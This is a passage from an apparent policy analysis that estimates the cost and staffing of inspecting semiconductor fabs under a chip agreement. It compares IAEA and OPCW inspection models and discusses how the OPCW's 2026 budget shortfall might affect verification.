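E is the plant's yearly output in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts uranium more heavily the more enriched it is. For uranium above 1% enrichment, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The large reference plant described earlier would make about 500 tonnes of 5% product a year, which equals 500,000 kg × 0.05², or 1,250 effective kilograms. Its 4,700 tonnes of depleted uranium count for much less and add about 235. The limit is therefore 100 + 0.4 × 1,485, or roughly 700 inspector-days a year, enough for two inspectors to be at the plant almost every day.

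The IAEA cannot be working anywhere near this limit. In a typical recent year, its inspectors made about 3,000 field visits, which took about 14,000 inspector-days. Twenty plants inspected at the limit would use up all of those days. The IAEA has some 1,300 nuclear sites under safeguards, so the average site gets about 11 inspector-days a year.

A more realistic figure for a centrifuge plant can be estimated from the IAEA's schedule, which is a yearly stocktake with monthly visits in between. Suppose the stocktake needs five inspectors for a week, including travel, and each of the other eleven visits needs three inspectors for four days. The total is 35 + 11 × 12, or 167 inspector-days a year. The team sizes are guesses, but this total is 15 times the IAEA's average for a site and still under a quarter of the legal limit.

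The IAEA's safeguards budget is roughly €160 million a year, or about €11,400 per inspector-day, including the laboratories, cameras, satellite images and analysts that support inspections. If an OPCW visit takes three inspectors four days, including travel, it uses 12 inspector-days, and 210 visits use 2,520. Dividing the verification chapter of the OPCW's budget by that total gives about €13,200 per inspector-day. The two organisations therefore seem to cost about the same per day of inspection. The IAEA model is expensive because it uses many more days at each plant.

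### Scaling both models to 300 fabs

The table applies these figures to 300 fabs. It is based on €12,000 per inspector-day and 50 field days a year per inspector, about the average for the IAEA's nearly 300 inspectors. The totals are rough calculations, and neither organisation has published such an estimate.

| Programme for 300 fabs | Inspector-days per fab per year | Inspectors needed | Yearly cost |
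|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW-style short visit, once a year | 12 | 72 | €43 million |
| OPCW-style four-day visit on Schedule 2 terms, once a year | 24 | 144 | €86 million |
| IAEA-style stocktake, once a year | 35 | 210 | €126 million |
| OPCW-style short visit, every month | 144 | 864 | €518 million |
| IAEA-style stocktake plus eleven monthly visits | 167 | 1,002 | €601 million |

The four-day visit assumes four inspectors who each spend two more days travelling.

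The number of visits per year affects cost more than anything else. Moving from yearly to monthly short visits multiplies the cost by twelve, while replacing a yearly short visit with an IAEA-style stocktake only triples it. With monthly visits, the two models differ in cost by just 16%, because nearly all of the money goes on repeated trips that are much the same under both. A government that asks for "the IAEA model" for chips is therefore asking for both thorough stocktakes and frequent visits, and the frequent visits are far more expensive.

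The OPCW's marginal cost of €31,000 per visit describes a staff with some time to spare. At that rate, monthly short visits to 300 fabs would cost about €112 million a year, but making those 3,600 visits would require hiring hundreds of people. At the other extreme, a chip inspectorate that used the IAEA's full legal limit of 700 inspector-days at every fab would need some 4,200 inspectors and €2.5 billion a year, more than 15 times the IAEA's safeguards budget.

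Monthly visits look much more affordable if they are limited to the most advanced fabs. The combined system described earlier would visit 30 advanced fabs every three months and 30 others chosen by lottery each year. With four-day visits to the advanced fabs and short visits to the others, it would need 3,240 inspector-days, 65 inspectors and about €39 million a year. Giving the advanced fabs the full IAEA schedule of a stocktake and eleven monthly visits would raise the total to about €64 million a year. Inspectors could then watch the most important fabs as closely as the IAEA watches an enrichment plant, for less than the cost of one four-day visit to every fab, because most older fabs would go unvisited in any given year.

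### Costs that fall on the fabs

None of these estimates includes what a visit costs the company. At a chemical plant this is mostly staff time spent preparing the briefing, finding the records and walking around with the inspectors. At a fab, lost production could be much more expensive. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month and sells them at €15,000 each, a plausible price for a wafer of advanced chips, takes in about €3.6 billion a year, or €410,000 an hour. If an inspection stopped the whole fab for an hour, the company would lose more than twice what the visit cost the inspectorate.

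Most visits need not interrupt production, because inspectors can read serial numbers and production logs while the machines run. But fitting sealed counters to scanners or opening wafer carriers mid-production might interrupt it. Negotiators would be more likely to win chipmakers' support if they scheduled this work for when fabs stop their scanners for maintenance.

### Finding the inspectors

Seventy or a hundred inspectors is not many, but few people have the right skills. Someone who can tell whether a fab's reprinting rate is believable has probably spent years working for a chipmaker or for ASML, and both pay well. That experience would also make chipmakers distrust the inspector. A Taiwanese chipmaker, for example, would not want a former Samsung engineer reading its production records. The OPCW can recruit more easily because chemists who understand ordinary industrial plants are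 common and work in almost every country.

An inspectorate with few specialists could split the work. Counting scanners takes little expertise, so generalists could do it after a few weeks of training. One or two specialists could go with each team to check production records and chip types.

Most fabs are in a few places, so chip inspectors would travel less than the OPCW's do. The IAEA already has regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto, which shorten its inspectors' trips. If chip inspectors lived near the largest groups of fabs, a short visit might take 6 inspector-days instead of 12, and monthly visits to 300 fabs would cost about €260 million instead of €518 million.

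### Visits that did not take place

Inspections can fall far short of the plan when travel is restricted. During the pandemic, the OPCW carried out only 93 of the 331 OCPF inspections planned for 2020 and 2021, or 28%. It moved some of the sites missed in 2020 into the 2021 plan, but this didn't help much because travel was still restricted.

The IAEA kept most of its inspections going in 2020, partly by chartering aircraft for the first time. Its timeliness goals gave it a stronger reason to do so than the OPCW had.

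Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. After travel resumed, the target was 200 in both 2024 and 2025, and the draft budget for 2026 raised it only to 210. India called this regrettable in its October 2025 statement *Administrative and Financial Matters*, and argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 inspections without increasing its budget in cash terms. At the Conference of the States Parties the following month, India's statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* described 241 as "a restoration to the previous level" and not an increase. India said governments had already agreed to that number in 2023. It asked the OPCW to look for savings in administration first, and suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short.

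A country that has had hundreds of inspections asked for more, which is encouraging for supporters of the OPCW model. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* also welcomed the planned return to 241 inspections in 2027. Governments probably cut the programme because visits are one of the easier things to cut when budgets are flat and travel gets more expensive. Companies' fatigue with inspectors does not seem to have been the reason.

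In March 2026 the Director-General warned that even 210 visits might not be possible that year, citing a worsening security situation, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries. But he also reported that inspectors had made 91 industry visits since the previous October, 46 of them by the end of 2025, which leaves 45 in the first ten weeks of 2026. At that pace they would have passed 210 with time to spare, but a different problem arose later in the year.

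### The cash shortage of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told governments that the OPCW was in a "precarious situation". In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, largely because of missed US payments. A chemical weapons expert told Reuters that by October Washington had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for 2026 (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel, 2026). If it paid nothing more before the Conference, the United States owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the roughly €20 million shortfall.

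The OPCW's Director-General asked every division to pause its operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack* (2026). Inspectors made about four industry visits a week in roughly the last twelve weeks of 2025. At that rate, if the pause covers industry inspections, a month of it could prevent around 15 visits, or 7% of the year's total.

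Late payments had already forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserve in 2025, and it narrowly avoided taking more that November. When governments approved the 2026 budget, 32 of them were behind on their contributions, though most owed small sums. The reserve held about €8 million, which was enough for roughly five weeks of spending but was less than half the American contribution. It could cover a few late payers but not the United States, and it was empty by November.

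Governments had meanwhile been planning for more inspections. The Executive Council unanimously supported a revised budget for 2027 in October, and at the November Conference the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero welcomed the budget's "return to 241 Article VI inspections". Delegates were due to take up the changes on the afternoon of 23 November, according to TASS, a few hours after the Director-General had told them about the pause. There was no assurance that the money for the 241 inspections would arrive.

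The American arrears went beyond routine dues. In October, Koblentz (2026) wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The same month, Stricker (2026) pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had credited two agencies facing limits on their American funding with directly advancing US national security. Evidently, a government may not pay for an inspectorate even when it believes the inspectorate serves its interests.

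### What a shortfall would mean for a chip agreement

A modest cut in inspections would do limited harm. Suppose inspectors planned to visit each of 300 fabs once a year, with a 50% chance of noticing a violation on each visit. Over two years, they would have a 75% chance of catching a fab that cheated throughout. If they made 17% fewer visits, as the OPCW did when it cut inspections from 241 to 200, the chance would fall to about 66%. If they completed only the share of planned visits that the OPCW managed in 2020 and 2021, it would fall to about 26%.

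The formula understates the damage from a complete pause because companies would know no inspectors were coming. In a system with quarterly visits, a one-month pause would leave four months between visits, more than enough time for the three-month diversion described earlier.

An agreement based on counting scanners would survive a pause in inspections much better than one based on checking output. If a scanner left a fab during the pause, the next count would reveal it, though the delay might give a government time to install the machine somewhere else. For wafers that left during the pause, inspectors would have only the company's records to work from. An inspectorate that was short of money should therefore cut its output checks before its scanner counts.

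A government could also use its contributions as leverage in the dispute that the agreement was meant to calm. The OPCW bases its members' contributions on those of the United Nations, so the United States and China together pay about two-fifths of the total. Their shares would probably be larger in a chip agreement with fewer members, and they would also be the two governments most anxious about each other's fabs. If either stopped paying, inspections would stop in both countries, and the other would suspect that its rival had something to hide. American arrears under the CWC are embarrassing, but few people think the United States is withholding money to keep inspectors out of its fertiliser plants.

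Negotiators could reduce this risk by charging the industry. If each of 300 fabs processed 240,000 wafers a year, a levy of about €1.20 a wafer would pay for yearly four-day visits to all of them, and about €8.40 would pay for the full IAEA-style programme. Even wafers of older chips usually sell for more than a thousand euros, so companies would hardly notice the smaller levy. The CWC sets a limited precedent by requiring countries that have chemical weapons or former weapons factories to reimburse the OPCW for some of the cost of checking them. These payments come to only about €248,000 in 2026, and some governments are behind on them too. A levy would work better if the inspectorate collected it from a few scanner or wafer suppliers instead of relying on governments to pass the money on.

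A larger reserve would also help. A reserve big enough to replace the largest member's contribution for a year would have kept the OPCW funded through 2026. For the €64 million combined system, with the United States paying perhaps 30%, members would need to set aside about €19 million before the first inspection. They could pay this when they joined, since they would presumably want the agreement to work at that point.
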